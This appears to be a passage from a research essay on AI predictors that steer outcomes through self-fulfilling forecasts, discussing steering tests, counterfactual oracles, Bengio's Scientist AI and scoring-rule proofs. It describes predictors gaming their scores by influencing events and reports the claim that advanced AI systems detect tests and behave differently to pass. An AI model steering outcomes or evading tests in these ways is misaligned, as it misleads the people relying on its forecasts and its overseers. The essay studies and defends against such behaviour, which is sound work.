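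The reply is strong for predictors trained on a fixed record. Both views expect a weak predictor of this kind to pass a steering test, so a pass doesn't favour either view. The reply is weaker for predictors trained online, because they can practise steering. The phrase "trivially easy to counter" points to a different problem. Steering might appear early, and developers might remove it with a simple fix that stops working on a more capable predictor.

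### What has to stay the same

A failed test on a weak predictor is more informative than a passed one. If the light game leads a small learner to steer, its training rewards steering, and a more capable learner trained the same way will probably discover that reward faster. However, the error that worried Byrnes, lowering the wrong estimate, is a fault in reasoning, so it might be common in weak predictors but rare in better ones.

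When a weak predictor passes an experiment, the result supports a claim about strong predictors only if the cause of the good behaviour is still present in the strong ones. If the weak predictor behaved well because no training signal passed through its forecasts' effects, that must remain true, and keeping the code unchanged may not be enough. Suppose a newspaper runs several versions of its AI in turn, each for a year, and keeps the one with the best record. While nobody reads the forecasts, this selects for accuracy. Once depositors act on them, the same procedure favours versions whose forecasts make bank runs easier to predict.

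The way the predictor chooses its answer also has to stay the same. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that a model that samples one word at a time gains nothing by looking ahead, but thought that a system that reasons about several possible futures before answering might gain from it. If developers test the simple model and then add a search for the answer that best fits everything likely to follow, they remove the cause of the good result.

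Ignorance is the least durable reason a predictor might pass. The predictor may not know that anyone reads its forecasts, or may be unable to work out how readers will respond. Developers train predictors to know more about the world, including readers and AI systems, so ordinary progress will remove this ignorance even if no one decides to remove it.

Finally, the good behaviour has to extend beyond the tests. A predictor that developers have corrected for steering in the light game may have learned only to answer 30% when the question is about a light. Developers who test repeatedly and keep the set-ups that pass may also keep some that passed by luck. If a set-up that rewards steering has a 5% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries twenty of them has a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass. Retesting the passing set-ups on new games, with different readers and response functions,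 would expose most of the lucky ones, but not a set-up that passes every game because its predictor is still too weak to steer in any of them.

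## The case for relying on how the predictor is trained instead of on tests

A misleading pass in a test would do less harm if the predictor gained nothing from steering. On the design view, developers should therefore choose a training procedure that never rewards influence. If they succeed, it matters much less when steering would appear, because a strong predictor has no more incentive to steer than a weak one.

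Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist behind the most detailed proposal of this kind, has another reason for not relying on tests. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that the most advanced AI systems detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour to pass.

Some proposals change how developers score the predictor, for instance by rewarding it only for beating a rival. The two proposals below change what the predictor learns from.

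### Learning only from hidden forecasts

The counterfactual oracle proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke learns only from forecasts that nobody reads. For the newspaper's AI, it would work like this:

1. Each month the AI forecasts the chance of a bank run, and a random process then decides whether to hide the forecast. Suppose it hides one in a hundred.
2. If the forecast stays visible, the developers give the AI a reward of zero and end its turn. Only then does the newspaper print the figure, and the AI learns nothing from what readers do with it.
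3. If the process hides the forecast, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system stores it, waits to see whether a run happens, and scores it with a proper scoring rule. The AI learns from that score.

Let I be 1 when the process hides the forecast and 0 otherwise, and let S be the score. The reward is I × S, so the AI does best by forecasting the probability of a run given that I = 1. Nobody reads the forecast in that case, so this probability is a fixed number q instead of f(p), and the scoring rule rewards honesty again.

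*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion by diagramming which quantities affect which others. The state of the actual world no longer affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence that state.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the procedure on a very weak predictor, a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. It forecast the profits of 26 invented companies, which earned 25, 24, 23, down to 0 when the forecast was hidden. When the forecast was public, a company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast, so the influence slope was 0.6. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6.

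The network's error on hidden forecasts fell to zero. Its error on public forecasts did not, and the formula implies that their mean squared error levels off at about 19. A network that learned from public forecasts would have moved to the fixed point, which is 10.5 for the company in the example. The experiment confirms that the network learns the intended answer from the training signal. It doesn't test whether the procedure prevents steering, because the profits involved no chance and the network could not have gained anything by making them more predictable.

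A drawback of this training method is that forecasts are inaccurate when publishing them changes the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of a run in a month without a forecast. The oracle predicts 20%, a newspaper prints the prediction, and the true probability falls to 15.8%. The forecast is then slightly wrong for anyone who wants to know what will actually happen, but this may be what people want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that users who ask an oracle about future risks are hoping for predictions that defeat themselves.

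The method is also slow. If the process hides one forecast in a hundred, the AI has to make a million forecasts to learn from ten thousand of them. Some questions also require extra work. For an oracle to learn whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden.

### How influence gets back in

Hiding a forecast keeps influence out of training only if no other forecast takes its place. Armstrong and O'Rourke warned that after an answer is hidden, nobody should ask a second oracle the same question. Suppose the process hides the June forecast, and the editor still needs a figure and asks again the next day. The newspaper will almost certainly print the second answer, and depositors will act on it. The automatic system then scores the hidden answer against an outcome that the printed answer helped to cause.

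Rubi and Johannes expect this to happen in practice, because operators want answers to all their questions and will ask again in different words. Banning exact repeats wouldn't be enough, since the answer to a related question can reveal much of the hidden answer. A consequence-blind learner that gives both answers will drift towards a fixed point. The danger is greater if the developers keep whichever of several versions scores best, because that brings back the incentive that hiding the forecasts was meant to remove.

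Influence can also return through other people's oracles. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each have a counterfactual oracle and ask it about semiconductor prices. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will see its own forecast but people will see the other one, so it has to predict how they will react to the other forecast.

Two newspapers covering the same bank, each with its own oracle, would have this problem. If the first oracle expects the second to answer 20%, it will answer 15.8%. If the second expects 15.8%, it will answer 12.9%, and if the first expects that, it will answer 11.3%. The two oracles agree only at the fixed point, which here is 10%. With many oracles, withholding one answer makes almost no difference, so an oracle that assumes its own answer won't be published behaves much like an ordinary one.

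Developers could hide every oracle's forecast on the same occasions, but this would require rival companies to coordinate. Rubi and Johannes think the only full solution is for the oracle to predict a world in which oracles cannot exist. They don't know how to train one to do that, because there are no outcomes from such a world to score its predictions against. The oracle's predictions would also be less useful. For example, a world without AI might still produce good research on AI safety, but it wouldn't produce good policies for delaying dangerous AI.

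Hubinger and colleagues reached a similar position on language models. They considered asking a model to predict a world in which a randomly generated number had determined that everyone should ignore the model's output. The model would have to assume without proof that the number was random, and they concluded that the model should predict only worlds without powerful AI systems.

Armstrong later conceded, in *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, that the design fails if oracles cooperate without any contact. An oracle might reason that others like it will make the same choice, and choose the answer that would be best if they all gave it. This requires an unusual kind of reasoning, whereas an editor could repeat a question simply out of impatience.

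### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio is scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit developing a system called Scientist AI. To explain the incentive LawZero wants to remove, its paper *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team, who can predict the result accurately by forecasting a defeat and then playing badly.

The predictor in Bengio and colleagues' design takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and gives the probability that it is true. Training aims to make this probability match the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs (the *prior*) and a fixed dataset. The dataset records most text as a particular person's statement, so the predictor can learn that someone made a claim without learning to treat it as true or imitate it.

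Consequence-invariant training adds the rule that neither the training objective, nor the updates, nor the choice between versions may depend on the effects of deployed forecasts, whether real, predicted or desired. The rule would forbid the newspaper's practice of running several versions for a year each and keeping the most successful. Developers may add the events that follow a forecast to a later dataset as ordinary records, but they may not use those events to reward the predictor that made the forecast.

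Unlike a counterfactual oracle, this predictor doesn't have to assume that nobody reads its forecasts. Developers can ask it how likely a bank run would be if the newspaper printed 90%, which is f(0.9). A fixed dataset may not contain enough information to answer, because past forecasts and past bank runs often had the same causes. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating "toy opportunities for performative prediction" and adding the results to the dataset. These opportunities would resemble the light game, but their results would be evidence about how readers respond and would never count towards the predictor's score.

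Separate code, which the paper calls the *scaffold*, decides which forecast to publish. It looks for fixed points and chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. In the example of the newspaper and the bank, the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A rule that prefers the forecast with less risk of harm would choose 10%. If no forecast is exactly self-consistent, the code can choose the one that comes closest.

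The scaffold can also withhold a forecast if publishing it would raise the risk of harm too much. The designers specify the harm, and the predictor estimates how much more likely it would be than if nothing were published. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

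The complete system therefore still influences, by design, whether the bank fails, but people choose the criteria and can inspect them. If they forget to include bank runs among the harms, the code may have no good basis for choosing the 10% forecast.

Bengio and colleagues also express the training rule as a symmetry. If we swap future events that are equally likely under the prior and leave the past unchanged, the training process must treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. In their example, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the published forecast affects the chance of each step. A predictor with this symmetry cannot drive the marker towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to pull equally hard towards −5.

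The predictor could still drive the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image, and the paper acknowledges this gap. A bank run and a quiet month are not mirror images of each other, so the formal symmetry probably protects the bank less than the simple rule against using consequences in training does.

### A bound for every stage of training

If training reached its exact target, the predictor would report only the posterior. Real training stops short of that target, and the remaining errors could by chance combine into something dangerous.

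Bengio (2025) argued in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that predictors with goals of their own make up an exponentially small part of all possible predictors. That isn't reassuring by itself, because accurate predictors are also a tiny part of all possible predictors, and training finds them. The 2026 paper improves the argument by comparing predictors with similar training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce.

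It calls a predictor dangerous if deploying it, with the scaffold's safeguard in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than an agreed amount compared with never answering. The theorem then uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of loss, among predictors drawn at random as they would be before training.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise that share at any level.

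At a given training step, the predictor has some chance of being at each level of loss. At every level, its chance of being dangerous is at most C_bad × R_shell. Averaging over the levels gives the same limit:

P(dangerous at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose that at most one random predictor in a billion is dangerous at any level, and that training raises this share at most a thousandfold. The chance of a dangerous predictor at any given step is then at most one in a million.

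This result covers half-trained predictors because the limit is the same at every level of loss. An appendix to the paper gives a simpler result that covers only the end of training, when the predictor approaches the posterior and shares its safety.

The bound applies to each step separately, so the chance that a training run produces a dangerous predictor at some step could be higher. A developer who deploys the predictor from a step chosen in advance needs only the bound for that step.

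If both quantities are small, the bound addresses the worry that testing one generation of predictors gives no evidence about the next, because the bound doesn't rise with the predictor's skill.

### Whether the two quantities are small

The theorem is short algebra. Its usefulness depends on the two quantities, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice.

They expect R_shell to be small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. They give the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to approve 100 harmful replies to each of them, making 10,000 errors in the same direction. If 1% of predictors at a given loss made each error, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

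The paper presents this number only as an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the number depends heavily on that assumption. If a predictor that misjudges the conversation with one user makes the same mistakes with all the others, there are only 100 independent errors and the share is 10^−200. If all 10,000 errors come from one blind spot, such as a failure to notice slow manipulation, the share is 1%. A neural network uses the same weights to answer every question, so some such blind spots are likely. The paper's appendix describes a related problem: dangerous errors may be common if they lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises.

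C_bad is harder to judge. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be small because no training signal points towards harmful predictors, so training could favour them only by accident. Langosco's argument about generalisation casts doubt on this, because training may favour predictors that plan, and some of those may use their plans to influence events. Training would then raise the share of dangerous predictors without rewarding harmful outcomes.

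A predictor that reports its honest estimate and one that seeks the best score may fit a fixed dataset equally well, so training on such a dataset doesn't determine which kind results. The rule on training removes the direct reason to steer outcomes, but someone still has to show that no indirect reason replaces it.

### What sampling can refute

The paper proposes a way to test part of the argument. Researchers would randomly initialize many networks, train many others independently, and sort them all by loss. They would then search for dangerous predictors within a narrow range of loss, especially where training produces the most predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but the claim could still be false if they found none.

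If researchers sampled 3,000 predictors at one level of loss and found no dangerous ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand predictors at that level were dangerous. To be equally confident that the share was below one in a billion, they would need to sample about three billion predictors and have a reliable way to recognise the dangerous ones.

Suitable samples would also be hard to find, because a random network almost never performs as well as a trained one. Bengio and colleagues suggest borrowing sampling methods from statistical physics, but conclude that certification also needs a structural argument.

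They also describe a check on C_bad. Researchers could take predictors with similar loss, use a proxy measure to identify the dangerous ones, and test whether anything available to the training process, such as the gradients, predicts which ones those are. If it does, training could concentrate on the dangerous predictors by accident.

The design view therefore still needs experiments, but these test the assumptions about training, not whether a predictor steers outcomes.

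### One false belief can be enough

The assumption that harm takes many coordinated errors fits a long campaign of manipulation better than it fits a bank run, which a newspaper could start by printing a single alarming figure.

Suppose the predictor wrongly assigns a 90% chance to a run on the bank, whatever the newspaper prints. The scaffold identifies 90% as the only self-consistent forecast. It also calculates that printing this figure would do no harm, since the predictor gives the same 90% chance if the newspaper stays silent. The newspaper prints 90%, depositors panic, and the true probability of a run becomes 90%.

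The predictor has given wrong answers here about what would happen after a 10% forecast, after a 60% forecast and after silence. But one false belief explains all three, so they fit together without any further coordination. The share of predictors with such a belief might be small but still far larger than 10^−20000.

Bengio and colleagues limit their argument to harms that require either many errors or very large ones, and they exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. A single self-fulfilling forecast can therefore fall outside the argument. Estimating a bank's risk at 90% when the true figure is 20% is a large error, but it concerns only one bank and may hardly affect the overall training loss.

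Consequence-invariant training still helps, because it gives the predictor no incentive to raise its score by forming self-fulfilling beliefs about one bank after another. Any that remain are mistakes rather than steering. But such mistakes can survive retraining, because a later dataset will record that the predictor forecast a 90% chance of a run and that the run happened. This looks like confirmation, just as their bank's collapse did to Merton's depositors. The toy experiments would help by showing what happens when only the forecast changes.

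### Objections from outside the theorem

In Bengio's interview with 80,000 Hours, the host raised the objection that people could easily turn an honest predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action was to achieve some goal, then taking the most promising one. Bengio accepted this and now plans to build such agents himself, using the same mathematics to keep them safe.

Bengio also recognised the danger that a clever agent might find actions that the predictor wrongly judges to be safe, much as users find prompts that get round a chatbot's safeguards. Part of Bengio's answer is that the predictor should estimate how reliable its answers are, so that the system can reject questions that the predictor can't answer reliably.

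The same danger applies to the scaffold, because code that searches for the least harmful forecast tends to find forecasts whose harm the predictor has underestimated. The risk is modest when the forecast is a single probability, since there are few values to search, but it grows if the system chooses among written answers.

The guarantee also covers only one predictor. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it holds when several predictors interact, and such interaction could lead counterfactual oracles to a fixed point. Their scaffold might handle this by predicting what would happen after both newspapers publish, but that would require information about how the other newspaper chooses its forecasts.

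Robert Wiblin, the host, reports two more criticisms. Critics say that the approach would be less technically solid in practice, and that it may arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. Bengio replies that it can use the same raw data and most of the same methods as current systems, and that it need not take a decade. An important part is still unfinished. The paper sets out requirements for converting text into records of who said what, but gives no complete algorithm for doing so. Until developers can build predictors this way, they will have to find out whether their existing ones will steer.

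## Whether a test must allow several self-fulfilling answers

Steering is easiest to picture when a predictor has several correct answers to choose from. The newspaper's AI could announce a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run and be right whichever it chose, so its choice might reveal what it is optimising for. But a predictor can also gain by steering when only one forecast would be correct. This matters for cheap tests, which would rarely allow several correct forecasts, because readers have to respond strongly to a forecast before a second self-fulfilling answer appears. Steering looks different in the two settings, and some predictors need testing in both.

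### When a second fixed point appears

Simon's 1954 proof and the one in Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events*, from the same year, show that at least one fixed point exists when people's response is continuous. The number of fixed points depends on the influence slope. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, each extra percentage point on the forecast adds less than a percentage point to the true probability. The gap between the true probability and the forecast, f(p) − p, therefore falls as p rises, so there is exactly one fixed point.

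Several fixed points require readers to respond more strongly to the forecast. Forecasts of 10% and 60% would both be correct if published, so raising the forecast from 10% to 60% raises the true probability of a run on the newspaper's bank by the same 50 points. The average slope between them is therefore exactly 1, and somewhere in that range a one-point change in the forecast must change that probability by at least one point. The slope is 0.4 at 10%, about 1.2 at 60% and 0.64 at 90%. Studies of persuasion can help to show how often real readers respond this strongly.

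A negative slope is also below 1, so however strongly people react against a forecast, there is only one fixed point as long as the reaction is continuous.

If the response jumps, there may be no fixed point. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the wave and a wave always follows without it, every forecast is wrong. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that even an otherwise well-behaved economy may also have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the prediction uses only a very narrow class of data.

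A forecaster in the Covid example could still be right on average by choosing at random between 49% and 51%. Waves would then follow about half the time, matching the average forecast. Perdomo shows that a forecaster can always achieve some form of statistical accuracy, however predictions influence the data. But a game without a fixed point makes a poor steering test, because an honest predictor has no correct answer to give.

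### A game with two correct answers

An upward jump gives the simplest game with two fixed points. Suppose a light comes on 10% of the time after any forecast below 50%, and 80% of the time after any other forecast. Forecasts of 10% and 80% are both correct. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for the 10% forecast and 0.16 for the 80% forecast, only because the light is less predictable after the 80% forecast. A predictor that minimizes this penalty will choose 10%, but for one that selects only for correctness, neither forecast is better.

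A single choice of 10% is weak evidence of steering, because the predictor might be biased towards low numbers or towards forecasting that lights will be off. The experimenter can check by changing which answer makes the light easier to predict. Suppose the light now comes on 95% of the time after a high forecast. The penalty for the high answer drops to 0.0475, so a predictor that minimises its penalty will switch to 95%. The 10% forecast is still correct and its penalty is still 0.09, so a predictor biased towards low numbers will keep choosing it. The clearest sign of steering is that the predictor switches answers each time the experimenter changes which one is easier.

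Checking the predictor's accuracy can't replace this test, since both answers are perfectly accurate. A system that publishes only fixed points, like the one Bengio and colleagues propose, can steer outcomes only by choosing among correct forecasts, so a game with one fixed point couldn't show how it chooses.

The test can still give a false alarm if the predictor learns from small samples. Suppose a consequence-blind learner watches ten rounds, counts how often the light came on, and announces that frequency for the next ten. After a high forecast, the light has an 80% chance of coming on each round. In 0.64% of ten-round batches it comes on four times or fewer, and the learner moves to the low answer. After a low forecast, the light comes on five times or more in only 0.16% of batches, so the learner moves back to the high answer less often. It therefore spends about 80% of its time near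 the low answer of 10%. If the experimenter raises the light's chance after a high forecast from 80% to 95%, the learner spends nearly all of its time near 95% instead.

This learner spends more time at the easier answer without steering toward it. Outcomes vary less there, so random variation is less likely to push the learner across the 50% line. If each update used 100 rounds, the learner would almost never cross the line and would stay on whichever side it started.

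Experimenters can also avoid the false alarm by changing the score without changing how the light works. For example, they can take a fixed amount r off the penalty whenever the light comes on. If forecasts had no influence, the expected discount would be the same for every forecast, and an honest forecast would still score best. But here the discount averages 0.8r after an 80% forecast and only 0.1r after a 10% forecast, so the 80% forecast scores better once r is above 0.1. The learner that counts outcomes ignores the discount, so a switch to 80% can't be due to sampling noise. A predictor that switches has either taken its influence into account or misunderstood the scoring. Experimenters can tell which by adding rounds in which the forecast has no influence, where the discount should make no difference.

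### Steering around a single answer

The earlier light game had only one correct forecast, 30%, and a predictor could still gain by moving away from it. To see how the best move depends on the influence slope, suppose the light responds according to

f(p) = 0.6 + b(p − 0.6),

where b is the influence slope. As long as b is below 1, the only correct forecast is 60%. Let x be the distance between the published forecast and 60%. The misreporting part of the Brier penalty is (1 − b)²x², and the uncertainty part is 0.24 − 0.2bx − b²x². Together they come to

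0.24 − 0.2bx + (1 − 2b)x².

For a small positive x, the middle term outweighs the last one, so exaggerating slightly always pays if the forecast has any positive influence. When b is below 0.5, the penalty is lowest at

x = 0.1b/(1 − 2b),

or at a forecast of 100% if the formula would go past it.

| Influence slope | Best-scoring forecast | True probability after it | Gain over the correct forecast |
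|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.04 |

At a slope of 0.1, even a perfect steerer misses the correct forecast by little more than a point. If it rounded its answers to the nearest five points, it would give 60%, as an honest predictor would, until the slope passed one sixth. At higher slopes its best forecast rises quickly, reaching 80% at 0.4 and 100% at about 0.44. An experimenter who tested slopes of 0.1 and 0.2 and drew a straight line through the results would expect a forecast of about 70% at 0.5 instead of 100%.

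The Brier score causes some of this abruptness. The logarithmic score penalizes extreme forecasts much more heavily when they are wrong. Under it, the best forecasts at slopes of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5 are about 63%, 73% and 82%. Small influence is just as hard to detect, but the forecasts don't jump to 100%.

The location of the fixed point also matters. Under the Brier score, 50% is a bad choice, even though it looks neutral. The uncertainty about the light barely changes as its probability moves slightly away from 50%, so for slopes below 0.5 the correct forecast also scores best, and even a perfect steerer would give it and pass the test.

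Moving the fixed point from 60% to 40% reverses the direction of steering, and the best forecast at a slope of 0.2 becomes 36.7%. This gives the experimenter the same kind of check as changing which answer is easier in the two-answer game. The experimenter needs the check because a gap between forecasts and outcomes doesn't prove steering. At a slope of 0.4, a steerer's forecast is 12 points above the true probability, but a predictor that has misjudged how the light works might also be 12 points off. There is little reason to expect misjudgment alone to produce forecasts that are too high when the fixed point is above 50% and too low when it is below.

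### What the choice of scoring rule can fix

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule solves the problem in general. A rule is strictly proper if an honest forecast is the only best forecast when forecasts have no influence. For any such rule and any number strictly between 0 and 1, there is a response function that has that number as its only fixed point and a slope below 1 everywhere, but under which another forecast scores better than the fixed point.

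The proof starts with readers whose reactions make the true probability equal whatever is forecast. Every forecast is then correct, but strictly proper rules give some a better expected score than others. Under the Brier score, for example, a forecast of 100% has an expected penalty of 0, while a forecast of 60% has one of 0.24. If there is also a slight pull towards 60%, so that the true probability is always 1% of the way from the forecast back to 60%, only the 60% forecast is correct. A forecast of 100% now leads to a true probability of 99.6% and an expected penalty of 0.004, which is still far better than 0.24. Under any strictly proper rule, a weak enough pull towards a worse-scoring forecast makes it the only correct one, while the better-scoring forecast keeps its advantage.

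Oesterheld and colleagues also show that the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 if the response function is smooth and drawn at random from a distribution that doesn't favour any exact values. A two-outcome forecast can be both only if the influence slope is exactly zero at that point or the rule's honest score is flat there, which for the Brier score is at 50%. The two-answer game is an exception because its response is flat on either side of the jump.

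A small slope limits how large the misreporting can be. Under the Brier score with two outcomes, the best-scoring forecast misses the true probability by no more than the slope times the forecast's distance from 50%. In the table, the forecast at a slope of 0.4 is 80%, which is 30 points from 50%, so the limit is 12 points, and the gap equals it. If the slope is never more than 0.2, the gap can't exceed 10 points and the forecast can't be more than 12.5 points from the fixed point.

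With two outcomes, a developer who knows an upper limit on the slope can choose a rule that makes the gap as small as desired, but the rule will penalize similar errors very differently depending on the true probability. If the exponential rule used in the proof is set to keep the gap within one point for slopes up to 0.5, it penalizes a small misreport about 4,000 times as heavily when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained under that rule might learn very little about events with probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has this kind of imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted gap shrinks.

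Even this rule leaves a reason to steer when there are several fixed points, because it still favours the highest or the lowest. For forecasts over three or more outcomes, no rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. When influence is weak, the smallest gap any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to the slope.

Oesterheld and colleagues then simulated predictors that always gave the best-scoring forecast. With two outcomes and straight-line responses like the one in the table, the largest gaps matched the limit when the slope was 0.5 or less. At steeper slopes the gaps shrank, because outcomes followed the forecasts so closely that even a 100% forecast was nearly correct.

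For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random linear responses and got results for 948 of them. They measured the gap as the straight-line distance between the forecast probabilities and the true ones. The average gap was 0.10, about what a predictor would get by overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven. On average, the forecast was 0.15 from the fixed point.

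In these simulations, the strength of influence correlated only weakly (0.31) with the size of the gap. The position of the fixed point had a larger but less reliable effect. An experimenter working with several outcomes therefore can't count on stronger influence to make steering visible, and would do better to first calculate the best-scoring forecast for the game and check that it is noticeably far from the correct one.

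In an online discussion of an earlier version of this work, one of the researchers said that having a unique fixed point is probably safer. The examples here mostly support that. In the two-answer game, the predictor's choice changes the chance of the light coming on by 70 percentage points. With one fixed point and a slope of 0.2, a predictor that tries to steer the outcome can change that chance by less than one point. But with one fixed point and a slope of 0.5, steering raises it from 60% to 80%, so a unique and harmless fixed point doesn't by itself make a predictor safe.

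### Forecasts that depend on what readers do

Changing the question can also produce a single correct answer. Boeken and colleagues study *conditional forecasts*, which give a separate probability for each thing that readers might do. In the Covid example, the forecaster would give a 0% chance of a wave with social distancing and a 100% chance without it. Those probabilities are correct whatever the government does after reading them, so a correct forecast exists again.

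This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the stated action. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if all we know is which quantities can affect which others, this condition is also necessary to guarantee a correct forecast. The condition is hard to meet in the newspaper's bank example. The newspaper could ask for the chance of a run with and without an emergency loan from the central bank, but depositors would read both figures and might still panic. Conditioning on what the depositors do would remove the influence but leave nothing to predict, since a run consists of many depositors withdrawing.

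The score can reward a false forecast even when conditional forecasts have a single correct answer. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example in which a reader chooses between two actions and takes the one with the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50% for the first action and 25% for the second. If the forecaster reports these figures, the reader takes the first action and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. Reporting 20% for the first action and 25% for the second leads the reader to take the second instead, which lowers the expected penalty to about 0.19. The recorded outcomes don't reveal the false forecast because nobody tries the first action.

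They prove that the flaw extends beyond the Brier score. If there are no limits on how a forecast may affect readers' actions, any ordinary proper scoring rule that gives better expected scores for events that are easier to predict will reward misreporting in some cases.

This game has two advantages as a steering test. The experimenter sets the chances for both actions and so can recognise the lie, which a newspaper could not. The reward for steering is also large enough that a learner comparing average scores would need only about 50 rounds of each strategy before the difference reached twice its standard error. The light game needed roughly 800 rounds at its strongest setting.

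One of the two main remedies Boeken and colleagues offer is to reward the predictor according to how well the reader's decision turns out. This gives the predictor an incentive to recommend the best action, but also a stake in the outcome, which Bengio and colleagues are trying to avoid.

The other remedy is to score only the misreporting and leave out the penalty for uncertainty. To do this, the developer needs repeated outcomes. Suppose readers take the same action n times after a forecast p, and the event happens in a share s of those cases. The score for that action is then

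(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The first term is the observed error. The second subtracts the error expected from chance alone, so the score equals the true squared gap on average. The calculation needs at least two outcomes for each action, and a single score can be negative. For example, if the forecast is 60% and the event happens in seven of ten cases, the score is 0.01 − 0.023, or about −0.013.

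This score no longer rewards a predictor for making events easier to predict, which was also the aim of the measure L* that Langosco's critic described. But it doesn't penalize the lie about the untried action, because it covers only what readers did. It would penalize that lie only if readers sometimes took each action at random. In a game with two fixed points, the score would be zero for both, so it wouldn't give the predictor a reason to choose the less harmful one.

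### Testing how people respond

All the games so far use simulated readers. For decades, economists have run experiments in which real people face several possible self-fulfilling outcomes, usually to study "sunspots", their term for random signals that matter only because people believe others will react to them. One of these experiments closely resembles a small-scale version of the newspaper's bank example.

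Arifovic and Jiang (2014), in *Do Sunspots Matter?*, had ten people in a room act as depositors of one bank. In each of 50 rounds, everyone saw the same forecast of how many would withdraw, then chose whether to withdraw or wait. Everyone earned more if nobody withdrew than in a run, but if too many others withdrew, a depositor earned less by waiting than by withdrawing. The experimenters explained in the instructions that the forecasts came from a random sequence and that they knew no better than the participants how many would withdraw. In six practice rounds beforehand, the experimenters set the withdrawals so that the forecasts came true.

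Waiting paid off only if at least 20%, 70% or 90% of depositors waited, depending on the treatment. In theory, all three treatments had two self-fulfilling outcomes, a run and no run, and the forecast could determine which one occurred, but it did so in only one treatment.

| Share who must wait | Average withdrawals after a low forecast | Average withdrawals after a high forecast |
|---|---|---|
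| 20% | 0.2 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 |
| 70%, in the four sessions that followed the forecasts throughout | 0.4 to 2.1 of 10 | 7.8 to 8.5 of 10 |
| 90% | 8.1 of 10 | 8.8 of 10 |

People ignored the forecasts when waiting was clearly safe or clearly risky, and followed them when they couldn't tell what the others would do. Even then, participants in two of the six sessions in the 70% treatment stopped following the forecasts about halfway through and settled into a permanent run. An experimenter who calculated the fixed points from theory and put a predictor in the 20% or 90% game would have given it almost no influence, so a null result would have been very weak evidence.

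Sessions lasted about 50 minutes and paid participants about $14 each on average, so payments for all 18 sessions totaled roughly $2,500. A bank run in the experiment did participants no harm beyond a few dollars of lost earnings.

How closely people follow a forecast also depends on what other information they can see. Duffy and Fisher (2005), in *Sunspots in the Laboratory*, ran a market that could settle at either a high or a low price and announced a random forecast of which price would occur. Traders coordinated on the forecast in every session when they submitted sealed bids and the market set one price for everyone, but in fewer than half the sessions when they could watch bids and offers arrive. The wording mattered too, because traders needed a shared understanding of what the announcement meant. A test that needs forecasts to have strong influence should therefore word them plainly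 and give readers little other information.

People will even follow a forecast to an outcome that is worse for all of them. In *Are Sunspots Learnable?* (Arifovic, Evans and Kostyshyna, 2019), participants acted as firms that predicted how many workers the other firms would hire. High employment was more profitable for everyone, but groups often moved to low employment after a random announcement forecast it. Groups paid for accurate predictions instead of profits followed the announcements more precisely.

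The forecasts in these experiments were random, so nobody was steering. Such experiments are a useful first stage for a steering test. Before letting a predictor make the announcements, the experimenter can observe how people respond to each random one, estimate f, and work out what a steerer would say.

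## What experiments on small predictors have found

Studying how a predictor would exploit people's response to its forecasts requires a predictor that learns from outcomes it can affect. Few researchers have built one, and most of the evidence comes from a handful of proofs and two sets of experiments on very small learners.

### A learner unaware of its influence

Vanessa Kosoy described a simple case in a comment on Maxwell's post. In each round, a learner forecasts either outcome A or outcome B. If it forecasts A, A happens 99% of the time, and if it forecasts B, B always happens. The learner tries to estimate the chance of A, which it assumes is the same in every round, whatever it forecasts.

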